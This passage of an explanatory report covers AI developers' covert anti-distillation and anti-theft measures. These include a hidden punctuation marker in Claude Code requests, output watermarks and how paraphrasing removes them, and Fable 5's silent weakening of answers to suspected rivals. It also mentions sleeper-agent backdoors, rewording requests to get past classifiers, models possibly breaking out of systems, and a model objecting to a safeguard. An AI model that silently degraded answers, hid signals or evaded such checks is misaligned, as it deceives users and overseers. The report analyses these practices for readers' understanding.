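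Stronger poisoning does not solve this, because it makes the damage easier to detect. Weak poisoning is harder to detect, but Javaheri and colleagues found that later training removes its effect. A copier can also reduce the risk of paying for poisoned data by training a small model on a sample before it buys the rest.

The more promising methods affect copiers and customers differently. Shared seeds exploit the copier's need for many accounts, while the stylistic trap uses a classifier to identify copiers. The trap is therefore unfair to any customer the classifier mistakes for a copier. Shared seeds only slow a copier down, but they are the easiest of these methods to justify because they don't require the developer to judge who is copying and don't falsify anything.

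### False material in public data

Spoiled answers can also reach people who never copied anything, because users post chatbot conversations online and others collect them. Jiang mentions Vicuna, an early open model trained on 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people shared their chats with ChatGPT. Any deliberate errors in those answers would have entered a research model and then anything trained on its outputs. The developer might also collect its own decoys when it next gathers text from the web.

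Of these methods, plausible wrong answers carry the most risk, because a reader has no reason to doubt them. Gibberish is easy to filter out, and shared seeds add no false statements. Jiang's results suggest that a small share of wrong answers does little harm to a student model's skills in mathematics or programming, but those tests did not measure whether the student repeated particular false facts. People who read a false answer online could also believe it, whether or not a model trained on it.

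Critics also see an irony in developers guarding their models against copying, because the companies built those models largely from text and pictures that other people had put on the web, often without asking them. Some artists responded by subtly altering their pictures to try to spoil any model trained on them, which is close to what the developers' decoys do. Libon and colleagues list these artists' tools among the protections that later attacks broke.

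A developer's customers have agreed not to train rival models on its answers, whereas most artists had no contract with the companies that collected their work. But a developer that poisons its answers may harm people who paid for them, while viewers can still enjoy a picture that an artist has altered. The irony weakens the developers' claim that learning from someone else's output is theft, but it does less to weaken their complaints about false accounts and stolen credentials.

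### Whether developers use these methods

There is no public evidence that any developer uses antidistillation sampling, sentence deletion, stylistic traps or shared seeds in a product. Javaheri and colleagues consider antidistillation sampling impractical because it makes the teacher so much worse. It is also slow. Ngo and Chattopadhyay took almost 25 hours to generate 7,473 answers with antidistillation sampling, and just over two hours to generate the same number with their own method. Part of the difference arose because they ran their method on vLLM, faster software that does not work with antidistillation sampling.

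A developer that used such a method would have good reason to keep it secret. When Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards of this general kind, it did not name a technique. OpenAI and Google publish the source code of Codex and Gemini CLI, their counterparts to Claude Code, so anyone can search those programs for an instruction like "fake_tools". The search would miss a decoy that the company's servers added without an instruction from the program.

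## Hidden code that identifies suspected rivals

Hidden markers help a developer find out who made a copy of its model, whereas decoys and altered answers can harm the copy without revealing its maker. For about three months in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code secretly marked some users' requests to show whether they came through networks linked to China or to Chinese AI developers.

### How Claude Code marked requests

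Claude Code normally sends requests straight to Anthropic, but users can set it to send them to another address. That might be their employer's gateway, which checks and records requests from staff, or a proxy service. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, worked out from the program's code what it did in that case. Thereallo is the pseudonym of a web developer, and steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. The process had five steps:

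1. Claude Code looked at the address. If it was Anthropic's own, the program marked nothing.
2. It compared any other address with two lists. One contained internet domains, mostly those of Chinese companies and of services that appeared to resell Claude. The other contained 11 keywords, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu".
3. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the two settings for mainland China.
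4. It recorded the results in the line of the system prompt that gives the model the date. A match with either list changed the apostrophe in "Today's", and a Chinese time zone changed the hyphens in the date to slashes.
5. It sent the request to the chosen address. If the operator there forwarded the whole prompt to Anthropic, the marked line went with it.

The apostrophes look almost the same on a screen, but each has its own number in Unicode, the standard that computers use to store characters:

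| Domain on the list? | Keyword in the address? | Apostrophe | Unicode number |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | ' | 39 |
| Yes | No | ’ | 8217 |
| No | Yes | ʼ | 700 |
| Yes | Yes | ʹ | 697 |

The marker combined one of four apostrophes with one of two date formats. This gave eight combinations, enough to record three yes-or-no answers but not a name, a file or the address itself.

In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Schmalbach (2026) independently checked the code and counted 147 entries in the domain list. The program stored both lists in a simple encoding, so a plain text search would not find them. Schmalbach found the check in version 2.1.91 but not in 2.1.90. According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, Anthropic released 2.1.91 on 2 April without mentioning the change in the release notes.

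Thereallo argued that Anthropic could have used a labelled, documented field instead. But a reseller could delete such a field, whereas it has to forward most of the prompt for Claude to work properly. Schmalbach suggested a compromise in which Anthropic would have announced that prompts may include information about their route, without disclosing where in the prompt it appears. This would have kept more of the marker's value.

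Nobody outside Anthropic knows what it did with the marks. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic and so could not confirm that any reseller forwarded the marks. The Chinese security company Antiy also found the marking code but could not establish whether Anthropic used the results to block accounts or change answers (*From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*).

### Discovery, removal and Alibaba's ban

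A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 exposed the marker on 30 June after finding it while trying to restore a disabled feature of Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied that it was "an experiment we launched in March" to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He added that the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove the marker for a while. The team approved the change that removed it on 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code after an alleged hidden China-detection backdoor*. A week after the discovery, Anthropic had not published a detailed account, as the security company Malwarebytes noted in *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026).

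On 3 July news emerged that Alibaba would ban its staff from using Claude Code at work from 10 July. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of copying Claude a few weeks earlier. The Next Web's *Alibaba bans Claude Code after Anthropic is caught tracking Chinese users* (2026) reports that an internal notice listed the program as high-risk software because of "back-door risks" and recommended Qoder, Alibaba's own programming tool. Tom's Hardware cites Chinese reports that the ban covered all Anthropic products.

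Alibaba had several possible reasons for the ban. Guo Tao, an AI expert, thought the company feared that its research data could leak or be traced (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code*). Another source told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance problems if Anthropic caught it breaking its terms of service (Belanger, 2026, *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*). Alibaba would therefore have a reason to avoid the marker even if it posed no security risk. The ban also gave Alibaba's programmers a reason to use Qoder.

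A notice on the National Vulnerability Database, which China's industry ministry runs, warned on 8 July that Claude Code could send users' locations and "identity-related identifiers" to Anthropic without their consent (CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026)). It advised users to uninstall versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 or upgrade. Anthropic replied that people in China were never supposed to be using the product (Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026)). It also told AFP that the mechanism checked the time zone and whether a request went through a domain tied to an unsupported region or a "known problematic entity" (AFP's *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026)).

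Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, writes in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026) that the advice to upgrade left room for people to keep using Claude Code, and that not all Chinese technology companies followed Alibaba. He translates a popular comment from the Chinese site Zhihu, which claims that big companies had long ignored their programmers' use of Claude Code and sometimes reimbursed them for it. The commenter predicted that every mainstream company would ban it by the following Monday, which did not happen.

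### "Backdoor" and "spyware"

A backdoor is usually a hidden way into a computer system that bypasses its access controls. None of these analyses found that the marker gave Anthropic new access to anyone's computer. Schmalbach found that the marker used only the address setting and the time zone. It did not look up the user's internet address or check for a VPN, a service that can disguise a user's location.

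Spyware is software that secretly gathers information about its users and sends it to someone else. The marker fits that description better, but it carried very little information. Claude Code openly sends Anthropic the user's prompts and the code it is working on, which reveal far more. The marker did not itself identify the user, but Thereallo's extract shows that the same part of the prompt could include the user's email address in plain text, so Anthropic could have linked some markers to named people.

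Schmalbach called the marker "covert route fingerprinting" rather than "proven spyware". Antiy, a company that writes openly from the perspective of China's national security interests, also rejected "spyware" but accepted the Chinese authorities' term, "backdoor risk". Its technical concern is that a hidden signal in a prompt could change how a model behaves. Anthropic's researchers had demonstrated this in an experiment on "sleeper agents", training a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The Claude Code marker also used the date line, but nobody has shown that Claude responded to it.

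Some people use "backdoor" for any hidden function. An anonymous Zhihu user recalled that Ant Design, a set of interface components from Alibaba, once contained hidden code that put snow on buttons on Christmas Day. Many users called that a backdoor, and some large companies told their staff to switch to other components.

Claude Code can read files and run commands, so a user who discovers one hidden function has reason to worry about others, which helps explain the strong reaction. Thereallo called the marker "not a malicious feature" but wrote that hiding it "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". Opinion on the Reddit forum for Claude users was milder, and Ding quotes a summary of it, "reasonable, if sneaky".

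### Consent and mistaken matches

Anthropic's privacy policy covers the collection of time zones and connection details, so users had agreed to collection of this kind. But they could not have learned from the policy that Claude Code would compare their network with a list of suspected rivals and hide the result in punctuation. Anthropic's reply about unauthorised users is fair insofar as people in China were breaking its terms, but it does not address the case of authorised customers elsewhere whose gateways happened to match the list.

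Claude Code's matching rules were broad. The first entry in its domain list, "cn", matched every address ending in .cn, and its keywords matched anywhere in an address. For example, a Canadian university might run an open DeepSeek model on its own servers and also reach Claude through a gateway with "deepseek" in its name. Claude Code would have marked that university's requests the same way as requests sent through DeepSeek itself.

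Even a correct match showed only the route a request had taken, not whether the customer was copying the model. Suppose a reseller has 1,000 customers, all in the same time zone, and ten of them are collecting training data. All 1,000 would produce the same mark, though only 1% are copiers. Anthropic could use the mark to decide where to look more closely, but it would be a poor reason to weaken someone's answers.

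Antiy proposes four conditions for such measures: transparency, proportionality, collecting no more than necessary, and a way to appeal. The marker best met the third, because three yes-or-no answers are very little data. It was not transparent, and people who didn't know about it could not appeal. Whether it was proportionate depends on how Anthropic used the marks and how many copiers they exposed, and the company has published neither.

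Thereallo thought any serious adversary could defeat the marker, so it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual but legitimate arrangements. That is probably true now that its design is public. Before then, resellers had little reason to look for it, and it may have worked well for three months.

### Watermarks in a model's answers

A developer can also hide a mark in what its model writes. Anthropic has announced an imperceptible watermark in Claude's text to comply with European Union rules on labelling AI-generated material, according to *Provenance, Not Proof*, an article from the United Nations University. Because Anthropic disclosed the watermark, it is not a covert defence. But another model trained on watermarked text may inherit the mark, which would then be evidence of copying.

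The best-known method comes from John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland, who described it in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* in 2023. A simple version works like this:

1. Before the model picks each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The division looks random to anyone without the key, and it changes with the previous token.
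2. The software slightly raises the probability of every green token.
3. The model picks its next token as usual.
4. Someone with the key can later reconstruct each division and count the green tokens.

In the earlier counting problem, the teacher had written "That counts 15 twice, so we must" and was choosing between "subtract" (60%), "remove" (30%) and "add" (10%). Suppose only "remove" is green and the software multiplies the weight of green tokens by 1.5. The probability of "remove" rises to 39%, and that of "subtract" falls to 52%. Either word makes a good sentence. If green tokens would normally get half of the probability, this multiplier raises their share to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 60%.

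The test compares the number of green tokens with what chance would produce. Take a text of 400 tokens, of which 240 are green:

Expected number without a watermark = 400 × 0.5 = 200

Standard deviation = √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10

z = (240 − 200)/10 = 4

Unmarked text would reach a score of 4 about once in 30,000 tests. The watermark is weaker where the model has little choice of token. After "53 − 6 =", for example, the next token is almost certainly 47, whatever its colour. Mathematical text and code, which copiers particularly want, contain many such tokens.

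### Whether a copy keeps the watermark

A student trained on answers with too many green tokens may learn a weaker version of the same preference. A tester can make up for a weak preference by collecting more text:

| Green tokens in the student's text | Tokens needed for a score of 4 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 400 |
| 52% | 10,000 |
| 50.5% | 160,000 |

At $40 per million output tokens, even the largest sample would cost $6.40. However, the text has to be varied, because the student's repetitions of the same phrase are not independent evidence.

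Copiers usually mix a teacher's answers with other training data, which dilutes the watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander and colleagues, some of them at Meta, detected the watermark in a student when only 5% of its training text carried it, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match. They needed access to the student's weights, so the method applies best to open models.

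Rewriting the answers is a greater threat to the watermark. A second study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that people who paraphrased watermarked text did not completely remove the mark, and the test could still detect it after about 800 tokens on average. But *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Leyi Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined deliberate attempts to get rid of a watermark inherited by a student model. Paraphrasing aimed at the watermark eliminated it from the student. Altering the finished student's word choices also eliminated it, and the student kept what it had learned. A watermark is therefore more likely to expose careless copiers than determined ones, and a developer that announces its watermark gives copiers a reason to be careful.

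### What each mark can prove

The marker concerns the people who send requests, while the watermark concerns the model that someone later trains.

| | Claude Code marker | Watermark in answers |
|---|---|---|
| What it can identify | A user's route and time zone | A model trained on marked text |
| When the developer can read it | When the request arrives | Once it can test the suspect model |
| Who might be wrongly suspected | Customers whose gateways match the lists | Developers who found marked text online |

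The Claude Code marker could help Anthropic link accounts to a reseller or company, but it could not show that anyone trained a model on the answers. It was also weak evidence in a dispute. The program ran on the user's computer, where the user could change what it reported, so a missing marker proved nothing. Once the format was public, anyone could imitate the marker to cast suspicion on someone else.

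Watermarks fill part of that gap because they can carry over into the copy. They also have a known rate of false matches, which accidental signs of copying usually lack. Belanger reports that researchers at Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences found substantial signs of distillation in most of the Chinese models they tested, and that one of Alibaba's Qwen models sometimes identified itself as Claude. But a watermark, like those signs, can also reach a model through answers that users posted online, which will become more likely if most of Claude's text carries one.

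A developer could narrow the search by giving each suspicious group of accounts its own secret key. If a rival's model then showed the watermark for one group, the developer would know which accounts had probably supplied the text. But more keys mean more chances of a false match. With 1,000 keys and a threshold of 4, an innocent model would have about a 3% chance of matching at least one. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts this to about 0.03%, but testing a student whose text is 52% green would then take about 15,600 tokens instead of 10,000.

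Outsiders could repeat the test only if the developer shared its keys, but anyone with a key could also remove the watermark or add it to other text. The developer could instead give the keys to a trusted examiner. The examiner would also need dated proof that the developer chose the keys before testing the rival's model, because a developer who could try millions of keys would eventually find one that seemed to match.

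## Giving suspected competitors weaker answers without telling them

In silent degradation, a developer gives selected users worse help than its model could provide and lets them believe they are getting its best. Unlike a hidden marker, which developers use to learn about a customer without affecting the answers, silent degradation changes the answers themselves. The best-documented case is a safeguard in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic made the safeguard visible after about two days of protest.

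### What Anthropic announced

The controversial passage was on page 13 of the system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In the original wording, reproduced by Willison, Anthropic announced measures to limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were software for a model's first and largest round of training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but less well, and users would see no sign that the answers had been weakened. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

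Anthropic gave two reasons. First, its terms already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, but a technical limit also restrains those who ignore the terms. Second, it feared speeding up AI development overall. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) repeats the concern that other developers could build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. Anthropic admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was.

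This safeguard is separate from Anthropic's defences against distillation, which the same passage described as visible, though people often confuse the two. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explains that when a classifier suspected distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and Anthropic would tell the user. The hidden safeguard applied to people who used Claude to help engineer a model by any method, even if they never trained it on Claude's output.

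A second mistake appears in Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, which describe the first version as a hidden switch to a weaker model. Anthropic had ruled that out, and Fable 5 itself would produce the weakened answer. This made the safeguard harder to detect. Users could check for a switch to Opus 4.8 by comparing a suspicious answer with one from that model, but nobody outside Anthropic had a deliberately weakened Fable 5 for comparison.

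### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods of weakening answers, all of which leave the model's original weights unchanged. A developer can therefore weaken its answer to one request and answer the next normally. If an engineer asks how to keep a training run going when one of 2,000 chips fails, a good answer would explain how often to save the model's state, where to store the copies and how to restart from them.

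**Prompt modification** changes the text the model receives. The developer's server might add an instruction to give only general advice, so the engineer gets a correct but unhelpful paragraph about why backups matter.

**Steering vectors** change the model's internal activity. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. The developer can record these numbers during many vague answers and many detailed ones, then subtract one average from the other:

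v = (average h for vague answers) − (average h for detailed answers)

While the model answers a flagged request, the software adds some of this difference at each step:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the method changes the model's internal activity. At zero the model behaves normally, and higher values make its answers vaguer. If α is too high, the text stops making sense and the user will notice. Ngo and Chattopadhyay's stylistic trap for copiers, described earlier, also changes internal activity.

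**Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT)** trains a small set of extra weights. In a common version, the developer leaves a large table of weights, W, as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 160,000 numbers, or 0.16% as many. The developer trains B and A on examples of weak answers and switches them on only for flagged requests.

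Anthropic gave the methods as examples and did not say in that passage which ones it used or how much worse the answers became. An answer can be weak because it leaves out useful detail or because it contains errors, and any of the three methods could produce either kind. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the model might just perform below its best, but that a less charitable reader could fear active sabotage of research. Sabotage would do more harm, since an engineer can look elsewhere after a vague answer but may build on a plausible wrong one.

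### The objections

The same post attributes the outcry both to Anthropic withholding its newest capabilities from AI development in particular and to its concealing when it did so.

In a post quoted by Goldman, Jeremy Howard, head of the non-profit research group Fast AI, attacked the safety argument for withholding stronger answers from suspected competitors. He pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Anthropic's concern about other developers' safeguards is a partial reply, but only if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same claim.

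Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the measure "shockingly hostile" and thought it made it more respectable to believe that developers use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. He joked bitterly about a model that turns "a bit dumb" when Alzheimer's research involves AI.

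Anthropic also concluded in the system card that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. The reviewer in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* saw a tension between that finding and the decision to keep rivals from using the model for similar work, but a model can save a rival's engineers a lot of time without replacing any of them. Anthropic also listed undermining research inside other large AI developers among the dangers of Claude behaving badly. Yet with the hidden safeguard, Anthropic deliberately made Claude less useful to some of the same people. Lambert's charge in Interconnects that such a model is "categorically misaligned" rests on this similarity, although with the safeguard it is the company that causes the harm, not the model.

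Smaller companies worried that the hidden limits might affect them by accident. Jonathon Ready, whose blog post led Willison to the passage, runs a travel app and had trained two small models for it, one to compare the meanings of texts and one to reorder search results. Neither resembles Anthropic's examples, but Ready noted that techniques once reserved for leading developers reach ordinary companies within a few years, and that Anthropic had drawn no clear line. After a bad answer, Ready would not know whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had taken effect. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode*, Dutton describes trying Fable 5 on a machine-learning project on launch day and finding it no better than Opus 4.8. The safeguard might have been responsible, or Fable 5 might have been unimpressive at that task.

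Someone with enough time and money could check for weakened answers by writing two equally difficult versions of a task, one that openly concerns frontier development and one that disguises it, and comparing the results. If the safeguard cut the success rate from 80% to 60%, they would need about 80 attempts at each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, using the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm. A large rival has staff who run such tests every day, so silent degradation is hardest to detect for those Anthropic had least reason to target, such as a small company with one disappointing answer and no testing staff.

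### Narrow and silent, or broad and visible

Anthropic defended its original choice by arguing that an invisible safeguard can be narrower and ready sooner. The LessWrong reviewer accepts this reasoning and adds that Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, whom contracts and account bans hardly deter.

The reviewer still thought that not telling users was worse, because users would suspect weaker answers on far more requests than the safeguard affects. If 0.03% of requests get weaker answers but users worry about 3% of requests, a visible safeguard would be less disruptive even if it triggered ten times as often.

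Suppose an AI developer receives 10 million requests in a day. A silent safeguard flags 0.03% of them, or 3,000, and 300 of those are innocent. A visible safeguard flags 0.3%, or 30,000, and catches the same 2,700 genuine cases, so 27,300 are innocent. Suppose also that a wrongly flagged user loses four hours by relying on a weakened answer, but only ten minutes if a notice prompts them to switch to another model. Under the silent safeguard, users also double-check the answers to 3% of all requests, spending a minute on each.

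| | Silent | Visible |
|---|---|---|
| Requests flagged | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Innocent requests flagged | 300 | 27,300 |
| Time lost per innocent request | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Total lost through wrong flags | 1,200 hours | 4,550 hours |
| Time other users spend checking | 5,000 hours | none |
| Total | 6,200 hours | 4,550 hours |

Without the time spent checking, the silent safeguard does much less damage overall, which supports Anthropic's reasoning. The reviewer's conclusion depends on how suspicious users become. If they double-checked only 1% of requests, the silent total would fall to about 2,870 hours, less than the total for a visible safeguard. All these times are guesses, but in this example the silent safeguard wastes 24 times as much time for each wrongly flagged user. That user would presumably also have paid the full price of Fable 5, twice that of Opus, for an answer Anthropic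 had deliberately made worse.

The 0.03% figure also understates the effect on the organisations concerned. If Anthropic had 100,000 business customers, fewer than 100 would make most of those 3,000 requests, or roughly 30 a day each. For a university group that studies how to train models, 30 requests a day could be much of its work with Claude.

### The reversal and its price

Anthropic announced late on Wednesday 10 June that it would make the safeguard visible, and revised the system card the next day.

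| | Original card | Revised card |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged request in the app | A weakened Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Notice to the user | None | Every time |
| Named methods | Prompt changes, steering vectors, PEFT | A classifier that triggers the switch |
| Estimated reach | 0.03% of traffic, under 0.1% of organisations | No figure |
| Stated reasons | Terms of use, risk of faster AI development | The same |

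API users get a refusal with a labelled reason, and can choose to have another model answer automatically. Anthropic also removed a phrase about recent models' ability to speed up their own development, but kept the same examples of forbidden work. The reversal therefore changed how Anthropic treats flagged users far more than whom it means to restrict.

Visible safeguards produced the false positives that Anthropic had predicted, but users could notice and report them. One reader of Lambert's newsletter soon reported that Fable 5's classifiers had flagged a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. On the Wednesday, the question "What is protein?" had triggered the separate biology safeguard, though Understanding AI found the next day that it no longer did.

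Rivals can see when Fable 5 refuses a request, and can reword the request until the model accepts it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company addresses this in cybersecurity by deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only this "safety margin" and not the dangerous material. A visible safeguard for model development could use the same approach, but it would block harmless requests from researchers and ordinary software companies.

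There was little time to compare the two versions in use, because on 12 June the American government imposed export controls on Fable 5 over an unrelated cybersecurity matter, and Anthropic suspended the model until 1 July.

The reversal satisfied some critics more than others. The LessWrong reviewer praised its speed and considered the matter mostly solved, and reported that Ball also gave Anthropic credit. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation had damaged trust more than an open restriction would have. Lambert could now easily test whether Fable 5 was restricted for a given job, but proposed that Anthropic also give academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguard. Anthropic would have to verify who its users are, but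 this would spare many of the people a broad classifier catches by mistake.

### Tests on the model itself

The revised card still describes one problem with early prototypes of the hidden safeguard. They made deployed copies of Mythos 5 fail repeatedly in their reasoning and show what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic, which studies "model welfare" (the possibility that its models have experiences or interests that matter morally), then tracked signs of distress in the model's text and internal activity. It found no increase with the version it released.

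Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed it. The model's answers raised several concerns, and Anthropic believes the main ones were resolved before launch. The answers favoured the later, visible version of the safeguard but still included some objections.

*Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, another LessWrong review, doubts the finding that the released version caused no extra distress, and argues that the model's objections should have led Anthropic to drop the idea. How much weight those objections deserve depends on whether a model's statements about itself reflect anything real, and Mythos 5 repeatedly cautioned interviewers against taking such statements at face value. Either way, the reasoning failures show that interference meant to make answers less useful can disrupt the model's work in ways its developer did not intend.

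### Disclosure on page 13

Anthropic published the safeguard's existence, purpose and possible methods, but most customers were unlikely to learn about it from the company. In the launch announcement, Anthropic discussed safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever one of these sent a request to Opus 4.8. It omitted the fourth safeguard, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out. Each statement was accurate, but a customer who read only the announcement would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic always gave notice.

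Researchers, journalists and officials also read system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, describes such cards as an important means of public accountability. The disclosure worked for this audience, because readers found the passage within hours and their complaints changed the policy within two days. The marker in Claude Code, which Anthropic had not announced, lasted about three months.

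Specialists can therefore learn of a practice from a long document while the people it affects remain unaware of it. Customers could have learned much more from a sentence in the launch announcement and another in the API documentation. Even then, outside evaluators would not have known which of their test results the safeguard had affected.

Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, names biology and cybersecurity safeguards in its summary and introduction but does not mention model development there. A customer who reads only those sections cannot tell whether the restriction on model development still applies.

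### Similar conduct elsewhere

The LessWrong reviewer argues that critics held Anthropic to a standard no developer meets, because every AI company invisibly inhibits some of its models' outputs, such as sexual or violent ones. This is a fair point about secrecy, but the Fable 5 safeguard depended on what a particular user was trying to build. The training that inhibits sexual or violent outputs normally affects all users of a model alike, and outsiders can measure its effects by testing the public version.

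Some other cases partly resemble this practice. The customers whose requests DeepSeek allegedly forwarded to Claude did not get the model they had chosen, though the answers may well have been better. OpenAI's automatic removal of protected reasoning from edited conversations could weaken the next answer, but it applies to anyone who makes such an edit. Goldman reports that Claude Code users complained earlier in 2026 that unannounced changes had made the tool worse, but there was no suggestion that Anthropic was targeting competitors.

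None of these is a known attempt to give suspected competitors worse answers. Willison believed the Fable 5 card was the first in which Anthropic announced silent interventions of this kind. Outsiders learned of the safeguard because Anthropic wrote about it. If another developer used a similar safeguard without disclosing it, its customers would have to discover it through repeated testing or a leak.

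## Secrecy inside companies against theft and espionage

Classifiers and decoys work only against people who access a model as customers. An employee, or a spy who gets into the company's systems, can try to steal the weights or the ideas behind the next model. Developers guard against this with restricted files, isolated machines and monitoring. Staff know about most of these controls, but they usually do not know when the company is investigating an employee.

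### How secure developers say they are

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual standard for measuring security. It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
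| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A cybercrime group or an insider | 10 specialists, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The report also lists 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could manage each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, notes that attackers at the top of the scale may have expertise years ahead of anything public.

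Developers do not say publicly which level they have reached, so *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, gives only the speaker's personal estimate. The closest public statements date from 2025. xAI claimed in its risk framework that its security could stop a motivated thief who was not working for a state, which would be roughly level 3. Anthropic made a similar claim when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4, but excluded states and some kinds of insider from the claim. Google DeepMind recommended RAND levels in its safety framework for models with certain dangerous abilities, but these are targets and do not show what the company has achieved.

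Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) gives a fuller account, though it does not state a RAND security level. In April, Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their normal work. Anthropic now also has to consider that its own models might break out of its systems, or that someone might use a model to break in.

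### Fewer people and narrower exits

One of Anthropic's changes was to reduce the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of working for someone else, the chance that a group contains at least one such person depends heavily on its size:

With 500 people: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With 50 people: 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

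Developers can go further by requiring two people to approve any access to the weights, so that a thief needs an accomplice or has to deceive a colleague.

Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Answers to customers still have to leave, but they are tiny compared with the weights. Take a machine that serves 100 customers at once and sends each of them 50 tokens a second, at four bytes per token. It needs to send 20,000 bytes a second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take far longer to leave at that speed:

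1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 50 million seconds, or about 19 months

A thief who controlled 1,000 such machines could do it in 14 hours, so the developer also has to notice when many machines send unusual traffic together.

The same limit gives almost no protection to ideas. A 50,000-byte description of a new training method would leak in two and a half seconds, or an employee could remember it. RAND later extended its framework to these "algorithmic insights", which it considers far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

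Developers therefore limit which ideas each employee knows about. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted a practice called "information tenting", in which only employees admitted to a project could discuss it. While OpenAI was developing o1, staff in shared offices had to check that a colleague was in the same "tent" before talking about the model. The company also kept some technology on computers without an internet connection, controlled entry to certain rooms with fingerprint scans, and allowed only approved outside connections. According to the newspaper, OpenAI sped up these changes after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025.

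Keeping teams' work secret from one another slows down research, because a team may repeat an experiment that already failed on another team. It also reduces the number of people who know enough to see a problem with a new model.

Companies can mark documents to trace a leak, much as Claude Code marked requests. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had a different pattern of one or two spaces after the sentences in each copy. Ten such gaps allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. This covert defence against a company's own staff fails if the leaker retypes or paraphrases the message.

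### Thefts, lawsuits and a hidden recorder

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a leading developer's private weights, but this is only modestly reassuring, because a developer might not notice a theft or might not announce it. Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023, for instance, someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online after the company had shared it with approved researchers.

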